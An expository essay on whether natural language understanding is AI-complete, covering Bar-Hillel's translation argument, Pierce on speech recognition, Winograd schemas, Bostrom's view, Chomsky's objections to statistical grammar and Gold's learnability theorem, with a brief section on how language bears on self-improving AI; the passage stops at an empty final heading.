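# Natural Language Understanding as an AI-Complete Problem, and What Fluent Language Models Changed

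## What is an AI-complete problem, and what does language have to do with self-improving AI?

Researchers call a problem AI-complete when only a system with human-level general intelligence could fully solve it. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and carry out the whole range of mental tasks that people can. The term AI-complete is informal, and its standard example is natural language understanding, which means grasping ordinary speech or text well enough to answer it, act on it or translate it as a competent person would. For decades, many researchers thought a machine would need general intelligence to do this. Some linguists doubted that a program could learn even grammar from the statistics of text. Large language models then became fluent, producing long passages of grammatical, relevant and connected text, while still lacking many human abilities. Fluency is narrower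 than understanding, so it does not by itself refute the older view, but it does bear on a second debate, over whether AI systems could take over the work of improving AI.

### The term and its analogy

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo is usually credited with coining "AI-complete" in the 1980s. Roman Yampolskiy's 2012 conference paper, *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, repeats the credit, citing Wikipedia. Its list of early users of the term includes Erik Mueller, who wrote a 1987 dissertation on computer daydreaming, and John Mallery, who wrote a 1988 paper on AI in foreign policy. Mueller thought that daydreaming was another AI-complete problem, and that solving any one of these problems would solve them all.

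By 1991 the term had an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. The entry applies *AI-complete* to problems whose solution presupposes building a human-level intelligence, and which are "in other words, just too hard". Its two examples are a system that sees as well as a human and a system that understands and speaks a natural language as well as a human. Both look modular, as if a team could build the seeing or talking part without the rest of the mind, but according to the entry every attempt so far has failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" the job seems to need. The passage is identical in the 1991, 1993 and 2003 versions, except that the editors updated the year given with "so far" each time.

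The word "complete" in "AI-complete" comes from NP-completeness, an idea in the mathematics of computation. An example of a yes-or-no question is "Can a salesman visit these forty cities and drive less than 3,000 kilometres?" You can check a proposed route quickly by adding up the distances. Finding a route may take far longer, and no one knows a method that is fast in every case. Problems with this quick check for a "yes" form the class NP, where "quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input (polynomial time). A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a quick mechanical procedure, called a reduction, can translate every other problem in NP into it. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that 21 well-known problems have this property, which implies that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of NP.

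No such reductions link the AI-complete problems. A reduction has to turn each question into another with the same correct answer, so both problems need an exact account of what counts as correct, and language understanding has none. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article he first wrote in the early 1990s, Stuart Shapiro concedes that no one has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, so no one can have them for programs. He nonetheless counts natural language as AI-complete, along with problem solving, knowledge representation and reasoning, learning, vision and robotics. He reasons that people have encoded, or could encode, virtually all human knowledge in language, and that understanding it takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. He is more openly tentative about vision, which he says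 requires general intelligence only "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough". These are reasoned intuitions, and people who share them can disagree about which problems belong on the list.

John McCarthy (2007), who gave artificial intelligence its name in the 1950s, wrote in *AI-completeness*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that the notion of AI-completeness was worthwhile even though no one had proved anything to be AI-complete. He proposed a candidate problem, deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid (true however one interprets its terms). Anyone who could do that, and could also produce the objects that such sentences assert to exist, could solve any problem that logic can state. Joe Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, replied the next day that the candidate looked AI-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in the class, but not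 AI-complete. Mathematicians have proved that no computer program can decide validity in every case. Unless human minds can do something that no program can, people cannot decide it either, which makes the problem a poor marker of human-level intelligence.

### Attempts at a definition

Some researchers have tried to define "AI-complete" as rigorously as "NP-complete", the term it was modelled on. An early attempt came in 2003 from Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who were working on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. They wanted problems that were hard for programs but that most people could solve. As Yampolskiy reports their definition, a problem is hard if no current program reaches a set success rate within a set running time, and if the AI community agrees that such a program is difficult to find. He remarks that hardness then depends on a vote of researchers.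 It can also change over time, because a problem may stop being hard when someone writes a better program.

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, add a human to the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine is an idealised device that works through a problem step by step. In their version it can also pass questions to a person, whom the model treats as an oracle, a black box that answers certain kinds of question in one step. More realistic versions can record, for each kind of question, how the person's answering time grows with the length of the input, how likely the answer is to be right, or how much payment improves the result. Shahaf and Amir then classify problems by how the work divides between the human and the machine. They wanted a common measure of progress in AI to replace separate scores for each problem. According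 to a University of Illinois account of Amir's project, he thought earlier researchers had missed the underlying difficulty by splitting such problems into pieces and solving the pieces in isolation.

The model allows real reductions. For example, text-to-speech software can read any written passage aloud, so a system that understood speech would understand writing too. But the model does not identify which problems will always need the human. A single program that works alone is enough to show that the human share can fall to zero. Showing that it cannot would take a proof that no such program could exist, and nobody has one for language. The model also treats the person as a black box, so it does not show which of her abilities a problem requires. People recognise faces with the same brain that they use for law and poetry, but that does not mean recognising faces takes general intelligence.

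Yampolskiy stayed closer to NP-completeness. He imagines a function called Human, which takes a string of text and returns a string of text, and which can do whatever any human mind can do. (A variant returns the average human answer instead.) An AI problem is one that this function can solve, and a problem C is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

1. C is an AI problem.
2. Some polynomial-time procedure converts any AI problem into C.

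Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The test meets the first condition because a person can pass it. It meets the second because the input of any problem that the Human function solves can be put to the hidden partner as a question, with the output expected as the reply. The book chapter *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness* (Yampolskiy, 2013) uses the same definition. From the test he moves on to question answering, which qualifies only if a question may refer back to earlier parts of the conversation, and from there to speech understanding. Chess does not qualify because a chessboard has no room to encode an arbitrary question.

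The proof is short because it follows almost directly from the definition. If a judge may ask anything, then a partner who answers everything as people do can trivially do whatever people can do in text. An actual judge, however, asks only a few questions in a few minutes. The proof also relies on a Human function that pools the talents of everyone alive. A machine that passed for an ordinary person would get wrong what ordinary people get wrong, so passing the test would not give access to those pooled talents. The variant with average answers avoids this mismatch but sets a lower standard. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, reports a broader complaint, the conventional wisdom among philosophers that the test is hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence, although he set out to reconcile that view with the strong contrary intuition.

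The definition also didn't settle whether natural language understanding, the most familiar case, is AI-complete. Yampolskiy took the problem from Shapiro's list as one to prove AI-complete, but the paper ends by listing it, with machine translation, among the "strong candidates" that no one had explicitly shown to be AI-complete. As contributors to LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk write, note, formal versions of the term exist, but people mostly use it to convey how hard a problem is.

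### Three claims that are easy to run together

Discussions of language and AI mix three claims, and the evidence bears on each of them differently.

- The completeness claim: human-level language understanding requires general intelligence.
- The order claim: machines would therefore master language last, or close to last.
- The learnability doubt: no system can acquire grammar by statistical learning from examples without built-in knowledge of language.

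Suppose engineers want machines that can play chess, drive a taxi, prove theorems and understand Finnish. Whether they succeed at each depends on how the work goes.

In one possible history, every program that tries to learn Finnish from text fails to learn the grammar. Engineers then have to write the grammar by hand, which takes so long that Finnish comes after the other three skills. The finished program understands Finnish as well as any Finn but can't learn anything else. In this history, the completeness claim is false, but the order claim and the doubt about learnability are correct.

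Suppose instead that only a generally intelligent machine can understand Finnish, and that it needs an inborn grammar to do so. Its builders raise it much as parents raise a child, and it can follow ordinary conversation years before it can drive or prove a theorem. In this case only the order claim fails. The completeness claim implies that a machine cannot understand language before it is generally intelligent, but a generally intelligent machine may still have most things left to learn.

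Finally, suppose a program learns to write faultless Finnish by reading newspapers, but keeps mistaking what people mean until someone builds a general intelligence, long after machines have learned to play chess, drive and prove theorems. This would refute the learnability doubt but not the completeness and order claims. A defender of the old view would describe language models the same way. A program's fluency is direct evidence about whether a machine can learn grammar from text, but it counts against the other two claims only to the extent that it amounts to understanding.

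### Language models and self-improvement

A language model is a program trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty for each prediction in training is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which large models have billions, to lower the penalty, and repeats this across a very large collection of writing. Developers don't program in any rules of grammar. Most developers then train the model further, using examples of instructions carried out well, rewards for answers that human raters prefer, and tasks such as mathematics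 and code where a program can check the result.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability driven by this loop. The loop does not guarantee an explosion, because improvements may get harder to find. If one generation of AI takes twelve months to design the next, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before, the rounds take twelve months, six, three, and so on, and their total stays under twenty-four months however many there are. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, every round takes twelve months and progress is steady. Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A take-off lasting a few weeks would be fast, and one lasting several decades would be slow.

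Language matters to self-improving AI because much of the work of improving AI consists of reading and writing. A researcher learns from papers what others have tried, takes a goal from a colleague in a few loose sentences, writes code to a specification, reads the error messages and reports the result. A machine doing the job would need to take in the same material, which is written for people. Yampolskiy, for example, defines programming as turning a description in ordinary language into a working program that meets all the requirements, including unstated ones. A student asked to write a tic-tac-toe program knows without being told that it should not take an hour over each move. Yampolskiy classed programming as AI-hard, and wrote in 2012 that no program could do it outside strictly restricted domains.

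If the completeness claim is right, a machine that fully understood papers, specifications and instructions would already have general intelligence, so AI could take over its own development only after reaching that point. If the order claim is right, language would be one of the last skills to arrive, and automated AI research would have to wait for it. Both arguments assume that AI research requires full understanding. If a program with a partial grasp of language can read a specification well enough to write useful code, machines could do some of the work of improving AI long before anyone settles whether they understand what they read.

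## Why did understanding language seem to require general intelligence?

Researchers first worked out the case in detail for machine translation. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), a survey of the field, the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told his colleagues that their goal was unreasonable. They wanted translation as good as a qualified person's, with nobody checking the output. His main argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, and starts from a six-word sentence.

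### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story in which a boy called Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it. Bar-Hillel supposed that *pen* has only two senses, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader immediately picks the enclosure, but he claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

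A dictionary lists both senses but gives no way to choose between them. Grammar doesn't help, because both are nouns and the sentence has the same structure either way. Most of Bar-Hillel's colleagues relied instead on the surrounding words. Warren Weaver had started much of the field with a memorandum that he sent to some two hundred acquaintances in July 1949. In it he argued that anyone who could see enough words on each side of an ambiguous word could always tell its meaning, since someone who has read a whole book is in no doubt about a word in the middle. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true of intelligent readers, who use what they already know, but that a computer has only the words stored in its memory.

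The reader knows that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen but small enough to fit inside a playpen.

Bar-Hillel's example is weaker than he made it seem, since *toy* and *Little John* are the kind of words that turn up near playpens, and a program that only counted neighbouring words might get this story right. Another of his examples, the pair "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen", is harder for such a program. Because *inkstand* tends to occur with words about writing, the program will translate *pen* into French as *plume* both times, which is wrong for the second sentence.

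Bar-Hillel's colleagues replied that the machine could be given the missing knowledge. He thought this meant supplying a "universal encyclopedia" along with the dictionary, and called the idea "utterly chimerical" because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, and so on forever. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so in the same circumstances as a person.

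That last condition is the hard part. A program reading about Little John would have to pick out the one comparison that matters from everything it could infer about boxes, boys and pens. The facts are endless, but that is no great obstacle, because a one-line program can compare any number with eight.

Bar-Hillel had no idea how often such sentences occurred, and was ready to admit that a whole article might contain none. But as long as some turned up, a service that promised the quality of a qualified translator would need a human editor. He also warned that partial success could be misleading. Suppose a Russian sentence of twenty words starts with tens of thousands of possible combinations of English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, only 81 combinations remain, and the job looks nearly done. Bar-Hillel estimated that no existing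 method could safely leave fewer than five or six words unsettled. He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and a few percent to be beyond any conceivable effort.

Three years after Bar-Hillel's critique, Oettinger (1963) thought it too familiar to repeat and agreed with its main outlines. Josselson (1971) reported general agreement that fully automatic high-quality translation was extremely difficult, if not impossible. Bar-Hillel had argued that a machine translator would need an encyclopedia and the ability to draw the right inferences, and that nobody could foresee building either. He had not said that it would need general intelligence. He advised having machines and people share the work.

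### Hearing as guessing

John Pierce, a research director at Bell Telephone Laboratories, argued that a machine would need intelligence even to transcribe speech, a task that looks much easier than translation. In "Whither Speech Recognition?", a 1969 letter in the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America, he wrote that accurate detection of sounds and a list of spellings would not be enough. He thought people recognise speech by guessing from a general sense of what the conversation is about, rather than sound by sound or even word by word.

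Furui (2015), in a retrospective also titled *Whither Speech Recognition?*, retells one of Pierce's illustrations. On a noisy train, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. The same sound reaches both, so the difference must lie in what they already know. Pierce concluded that a typewriter able to take down anyone's speech was impossible unless it had "an intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to those of a native speaker", which amounts to saying that even transcription is AI-complete. According to Furui, Pierce's letter led Bell Laboratories to stop its speech recognition research for several years.

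An October 1973 test of Hearsay, a speech recogniser at Carnegie-Mellon University, bears on how much guessing a listener has to do. Klinger reports the results in *Recent Computer Science Research in Natural Language Processing*. Five speakers produced 144 utterances, 676 words in all, while playing chess, retrieving news, diagnosing illness and using a desk calculator. The researchers then switched off parts of the program's knowledge.

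| What the program could use | Words it identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Sound, grammar and meaning | 89% |
| Sound and grammar, no meaning | 67% |
| Sound, no grammar or meaning | 44% |

Pierce was right that sound alone is not enough, because Hearsay missed more than half the words when it ran without grammar and meaning. But it needed little knowledge of either, since each task had a vocabulary of between 28 and 76 words and there are few sensible things to say to a desk calculator. A reply to Pierce drafted at Stanford in November 1969 had anticipated this, granting that typing out speech in standard English often requires understanding but pointing out that a program taking spoken commands may know as well as any person which commands make sense.

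Much of the research on language moved to small worlds of this kind. Terry Winograd's program of the early 1970s took orders in English about toy blocks on a table, and could resolve ambiguous instructions by checking where the blocks were. Klinger thought such systems were useful but doubted that anyone could extend them to ordinary language. As the vocabulary and the number of subjects grow, the combinations a program must check multiply until it can no longer finish in a reasonable time.

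### A test with the clues removed

If a program gets Bar-Hillel's sentence right, an observer cannot tell whether it used knowledge about sizes or picked up a clue from the word *toy*. In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed a test meant to rule such clues out. Each item, which they called a Winograd schema, is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words. Here is one of their pairs:

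- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

*It* refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Grammar allows either answer in both, since both nouns are singular and name objects. The sentences differ only in the words *big* and *small*, which appear near much the same words throughout English, so counting neighbouring words should give little help. A reader gets the answer by knowing that one thing fits inside another only if it is smaller, so when it does not fit, either it is too big or the container is too small. Bar-Hillel's readers used the same knowledge, but they also had the mention of Little John's toys as a hint, which these sentences lack.

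The pairing also defeats simple strategies. A program that always chooses the first noun gets one sentence of every pair right and the other wrong. Since the testers draw one sentence from each pair at random, it scores about half, the same as random guessing. They thought fifty questions were enough to rule out guessing, which would get 45 or more right only about twice in a billion attempts.

The choice of sentences matters. Levesque and his colleagues rejected a pair in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant in one version and carcinogenic in the other. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could answer without reading the rest of the sentence. They also rejected a pair in which a race car zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since race cars and speed are mentioned together in any large collection of text. They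 accepted the pair when a delivery truck replaced the race car.

The name comes from Winograd's example, in which town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because they feared violence, or because they advocated it. "They" refers to the councillors if the verb is *feared* and to the demonstrators if it is *advocated*. In an earlier version, in his 1970 doctoral thesis, the people who wanted the permit were women. Winograd noticed that anyone translating that sentence into French would have to decide who "they" were, because French has a masculine and a feminine *they*. So this was another sentence that a translator cannot finish without knowing something about the world.

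Levesque and colleagues thought it wildly implausible that any statistical property of *feared* and *advocated* could flip the answer. They expected success to come from writing down common knowledge in a formal language and giving the machine procedures for reasoning with it, but wrote that if statistics over large bodies of text worked better, "so be it". They claimed that a program that passed the test would very probably be showing behaviour that we would call thinking in people, but not that passing would prove general intelligence. The contest ran only once, in 2016, and the best of four programs got 58% right on a preliminary round of pronoun problems, according to *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a web page by the organisers Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz.

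### Bostrom's version, and the chess precedent

The best-known statement of the completeness claim in the literature on AI risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On page 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he reports that many people regard common sense and natural language understanding as AI-complete, crediting Stuart Shapiro in a note. He writes that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as a human adult would probably also have built one that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or would be "but a very short step" from doing so.

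This is weaker than a strict equivalence in two ways. "In all likelihood" allows for exceptions, and the second option allows a machine to understand language before it has general ability, provided that the rest follows soon. A machine would count against Bostrom's statement if it understood language as well as an adult, rather than merely being fluent, and then stayed far from general ability for many years.

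On the same page he describes how people had earlier reasoned in much the same way about chess. They had supposed, "perhaps not unreasonably", that playing at grandmaster level would take a high degree of general intelligence, with the ability to learn abstract concepts, plan flexibly and perhaps model the opponent's thoughts. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us very close to a machine that surpassed human intellect. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program that could beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

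Instead, a special-purpose procedure was enough. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on for several moves. It scores the final positions with a formula and plays the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. A shortcut lets it skip lines that cannot change the choice. IBM's Deep Blue combined this method with fast hardware, a library of openings and endgames, and some refinements, and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written while Kasparov still had the upper hand, noted that Deep Blue could not have answered whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate was.

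People play chess with a generally intelligent brain, but chess, like recognising faces, turned out not to require one. This does not show that the same would be true of language, because chess has only 64 squares and a complete set of rules, and no fact outside the game changes which move is best. Bar-Hillel showed that the meaning of a sentence, by contrast, can depend on the size of a toy.

In a note on page 264, Bostrom speculates that language, common sense, vision and movement have been hard to match because evolution gave the brain dedicated structures for them, while chess and formal logic rely on a limited pool of general-purpose resources. If so, human skill with language depends a good deal on those dedicated structures, and it is less obvious why a machine would need general intelligence to equal it. However, his list also includes common sense, which the pen and trophy examples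 require.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers set out the whole argument, but their pieces fit together as follows.

1. Ordinary speech and writing often leave open which word, sense or person is meant, and competent adults settle the matter from what they know about the world.
2. That knowledge can come from any subject. For almost any common fact, somebody can construct a sentence that one understands only by using it, or by using something inferred from it.
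3. Nobody can write all this knowledge into a machine by hand.
4. So a machine that understands language as well as an adult must acquire the knowledge some other way, and must bring the right piece to bear at the right moment.
5. Nothing short of human-level general intelligence can do that. (This is the weak step.)
6. Therefore human-level language understanding requires general intelligence.

Bar-Hillel argued for the first three premises, and the Winograd schemas test whether a machine has what the first two describe. Premise 3 is plausible, and premise 4 follows from the others. But premise 2 does not establish premise 5, because premise 2 concerns how wide a range of knowledge language can draw on, while premise 5 concerns what sort of system could cover that range. Pierce asserted something like premise 5 for speech, but his only reason was the way people listen, and that kind of reason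 had failed for chess.

The premise was easier to accept in 1960 because the alternatives looked poor. People discussing machine translation in the early 1950s had mentioned a machine with a "learning" organ as an alternative to storing everything, but they set it aside because such devices were still rudimentary. Writing everything down by hand was impossible and machine learning had barely begun, so the human mind was the only thing known to have acquired encyclopedic knowledge.

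Yet Shapiro's reason for calling language AI-complete suggests that a machine might not need to live a human life to acquire human knowledge. If people have put virtually all of that knowledge into words, the machine might collect much of it from their writing. A defender of premise 5 can object that this is circular, because a reader must understand a book before learning from it. The objection works if understanding comes all at once, but it is weaker if a program can start with something that takes no understanding, such as counting which words people write together, and pick up usable information about boxes and pens along the way.

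The second half of premise 4 matters too, because a system might hold every fact it needs and still fail to use the right one when interpreting a sentence. Bar-Hillel's chair example and the Winograd schemas both concern this problem. Anyone who rejects premise 5 has to explain how a system without general intelligence could choose the right facts as well as store them.

### Researchers who expected to do without understanding

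The dissent was as old as the argument. Weaver's idea about neighbouring words was already a statistical one, and Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey contained a section against the "overestimation of statistics", so he evidently had opponents to answer. Speech recognition later gave the statistical approach its clearest form. A program compares candidate strings of words by a product of two probabilities:

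P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right measures how well the sound fits the words. The second measures how likely anyone is to say those words, which a program can estimate by counting how often they appear in a large collection of text. Suppose the sound fits "the wind blew" and "the wind blue" equally well, and the first phrase is a thousand times as common. The program then rates "blew" a thousand times as likely. A table of counts thus supplies the guess from context that Pierce described. The program that estimates the second factor is an early kind of language model.

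The counts cover only a few words at a time, so they would settle "blew" but would not help with a pronoun whose reference depends on how trophies fit into suitcases. Speech researchers disagreed for years about whether that limit mattered in practice. Levinson (1995), in *Speech recognition technology*, introduced two papers that estimated machines' error rate at only about ten times that of people and predicted that steady improvement would close the gap. Levinson disagreed, arguing that machines were far from human performance and that the field needed a revolution in its thinking.

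By 2014, statistical methods had produced useful speech recognition and translation. On page 15 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom mentions that he drafted parts of the book with speech recognition software. He also describes how newer translation programs estimate their settings from large collections of texts in two languages, so their programmers need not speak either one. Such a program could learn how human translators had rendered *pen* when *toy* appeared nearby. Bostrom called the results imperfect but good enough for many uses, which is roughly what Bar-Hillel had allowed for partial methods. The dictation software is harder to reconcile with Pierce's view, since it was useful without anything like a native speaker's intelligence, though it could not yet follow a murmured conversation on a noisy train.

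Some who knew the statistical work well still expected other approaches to prevail. In his review of Hofstadter's book, Ernest Davis, who later helped design the Winograd schema test, compared two works by the computer scientist Eugene Charniak. Charniak's 1974 doctoral thesis was an often vague attempt to explain how knowledge and inference enter into understanding a children's story. His 1993 textbook covered finding statistical patterns in large bodies of text. Davis admired the textbook as clear, tested and solidly grounded, but he called it intellectually conservative and believed the thesis would have more influence in the long run.

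## Why did linguists doubt that grammar could be learned from statistics?

Speech recognition programs chose between words such as "blew" and "blue" by comparing the probabilities of word strings, but the linguist Noam Chomsky thought such probabilities had nothing to offer the study of grammar. He argued this in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), which shaped linguistics for decades, and in 1969 he called the notion of the "probability of a sentence" entirely useless. Linguists who shared his view also pointed to a 1967 theorem that appeared to limit what any learner could get from examples alone, and to children, who seemed to know more about their language than they could have learned from hearing it.

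### Two sentences that nobody had said

Chomsky's best-known example is a pair of sentences made of the same five words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless." Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognize only the first as grammatical. Chomsky thought it fair to assume that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model would have to reject both for the same reason. Since speakers can tell them apart, he concluded that their knowledge of grammar cannot rest on how often they have encountered strings of words.

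Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that this argument assumes, without saying so, that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. The crudest method does exactly that. If *green* occurs a thousand times in a collection of text and *ideas* never follows it, the method gives "green ideas" a probability of zero. Statisticians call this overfitting. A complicated enough curve can pass through every measurement in a sample and still predict the next one badly, because it has fitted chance features of the sample. The usual remedy for word counts is smoothing, which sets aside some probability for events that have not yet occurred. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a smoothing method that was in print by 1953.

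A model also needs some reason to prefer one unseen pair of words to another. Pereira's model gets it by sorting words into classes. The classes are hidden, in the sense that nothing in the training text marks them. To estimate how likely one word is to follow another, the model adds up the routes through each class c:

P(next word | current word) = sum over c of P(c | current word) × P(next word | c)

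Suppose the text never contains "green ideas", but does contain "green fields", "green paint", "new ideas" and "good ideas", so *green*, *new* and *good* end up mostly in the same class. If *green* belongs to that class with probability 0.9, and *ideas* follows members of the class with probability 0.001, then "green ideas" gets a probability of about 0.0009 despite never appearing. "Ideas green" gets far less, because words like *ideas* rarely come before words like *green*.

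Using classes also greatly reduces the number of parameters to estimate. A vocabulary of 100,000 words has ten billion possible pairs, but a model with sixteen classes needs only about 3.2 million parameters, so it has less capacity to fit chance patterns in its training text.

Pereira reports on a model with sixteen word classes, trained on newspaper text. The training procedure repeatedly estimates which class probably connects each pair of neighbouring words and adjusts the probabilities to fit. It uses no information about which words are nouns or verbs. The model calculates a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities along it, and it made "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal. Each sentence has four steps from word to word, so if the two opening words are about equally common, each step in the grammatical order is on average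 about 21 times as likely as its counterpart.

Chomsky's sentence is so famous that it might have appeared in the newspapers. In his 2011 essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig guarded against this by training a cruder model, without classes, on books from 1800 to 1954. It still made the grammatical sentence about 10,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. He also found that every pair of adjacent words in the two sentences had occurred before, so Chomsky's assumption that their parts had not was wrong if it covered pairs.

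These calculations refute the claim that any statistical model must treat the two sentences alike, but they don't make probability a measure of grammar. *Probabilistic Syntax* (Manning, 2003) lists another of Chomsky's objections, that probabilities also reflect facts about the world. People write about New York more than about Dayton, Ohio, for reasons unrelated to English, so a clumsy sentence about New York could score higher than a perfect one about Dayton. Comparing two orders of the same words avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether a single sentence is grammatical.

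Norvig replies that a yes-or-no judgment is often the wrong goal. Dictionaries list *quake* as a verb that takes no object, yet someone wrote "It quaked her bowels". A theory that sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical must either treat this one as an error or change its rules, which may then allow many sentences that nobody accepts. A probabilistic model can treat the usage as rare. The argument was still going when Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, responded to a proposal to base a theory of grammar on the probability of word strings.

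Norvig does accept a different objection from the same book. English speakers say "I never fiddle with electrical equipment" but "She never fiddles with electrical equipment", and they can put any number of *ever*s after *never*. If a model uses only a fixed number of preceding words, enough *ever*s will push *I* or *she* out of range, and the model cannot then choose between *fiddle* and *fiddles*. No model of this kind can capture English, however much text it is trained on.

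This argument does not rule out other probabilistic models, such as a probabilistic context-free grammar, which attaches probabilities to rules for building sentences out of phrases. For example, a sentence might consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and a noun phrase might be a plain noun 90% of the time and a noun with a relative clause otherwise. The relative clause can contain another noun phrase, so a few rules can generate infinitely many sentences, and the grammar can link a subject to its verb however many words separate them. It was an open question whether a learner could discover such a grammar from examples.

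### Gold's theorem

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold proved a theorem that many people took to rule out learning grammar from statistics. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains the proof clearly and lists many writers on both sides of the debate who had misread it. The theorem depends on exact definitions.

- A language is a set of sentences.
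- A presentation of a language is an endless sequence of its sentences, in any order and with repeats, in which every sentence of the language appears at least once. Nothing from outside the language appears, and nobody ever tells the learner that a sentence is wrong.
- A learner is any procedure that takes the sentences so far and returns a guess about which language they come from.
- The learner learns a language if, on every presentation of it, there comes a point after which the guess is right and never changes. It learns a class of languages if it learns every language in the class.

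According to the theorem, no learner can learn a class that contains an endless chain of languages, each with all the sentences of the one before and some more, along with another language made up of exactly the sentences in the chain.

For example, let Language 1 contain only the sentence "It was good". Language 2 adds "It was very good", Language 3 adds "It was very very good", and so on. Each of these is finite. The further language is infinite and allows any number of *very*s. The proof builds a sequence of sentences that defeats whatever learner one chooses:

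1. Repeat "It was good". Endless repetition of this sentence is a proper presentation of Language 1, so a learner that can learn Language 1 must at some point settle on it.
2. Once it has, start mixing in "It was very good". The sequence could now be a presentation of Language 2, so the learner must at some point settle on Language 2.
3. Add "It was very very good", wait for the learner to settle on Language 3, and carry on up the chain.
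4. If the learner moves every time, the whole sequence contains all the sentences of the infinite language and no others, so it is a proper presentation of that language. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely often, so it has not learned the infinite language.
5. If at some stage the learner fails to move, perhaps because it has jumped ahead to the infinite language, stop adding sentences and repeat the old ones for ever. The sequence is then a presentation of a finite language on which the learner never settles.

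A learner that hears only grammatical sentences can discover that its guess at the grammar is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. If the guess is too narrow, the learner may hear a sentence that the guess rules out, but if it is too broad, every sentence the learner hears will fit.

Linguists thought children faced the same problem. A child who supposed that English allowed "Sang Susan" as well as "Susan sang" would never hear a sentence that showed she was wrong, and adults give children little useful correction of their grammar. Yet children end up speaking English and not a larger language that also allows such sentences. Many linguists concluded that children must start with a restricted set of candidate languages, and that this restriction is inborn and specific to language.

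### What the theorem assumes

As Johnson explains, any single language, however intricate, is learnable in Gold's sense, because a procedure that always guesses that language will be right. Gold's theorem also covers every learner, with any memory and any bias, so it is no more an objection to statistics than to any other way of learning. People often misread the result as being about how complicated grammar is, or about learners with poor methods.

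The proof works only because the class contains the whole chain. If the only candidates were Languages 1, 2 and 3 and the infinite one, a learner could always guess the smallest language that fits and would eventually be right. Defenders of inborn grammar said it limits the candidates in this way. Without such a limit, a learner open to any simple grammar faces the whole chain, because a plain list of sentences is itself a simple grammar.

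The lack of corrections also matters, because being told once that "It was very very very good" is wrong would rule out the infinite language.

The learner must also succeed on every presentation, including one in which each longer sentence appears only after the learner has settled on a guess, which is not how parents talk to children. Success means finding exactly the right language, with no deadline.

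Johnson contrasts Gold's standard with what children do. Nearly every normal child, in nearly any normal home, acquires a language close enough to that of the people around her within about five years, after hearing perhaps 4.28 million sentences by one estimate. This is harder than Gold's task in that the learner must be a child and has limited time, but easier in that the surroundings are normal and a near match is enough. Success at one task therefore doesn't imply success at the other. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which hasn't stopped people from making calculators.

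### When silence becomes evidence

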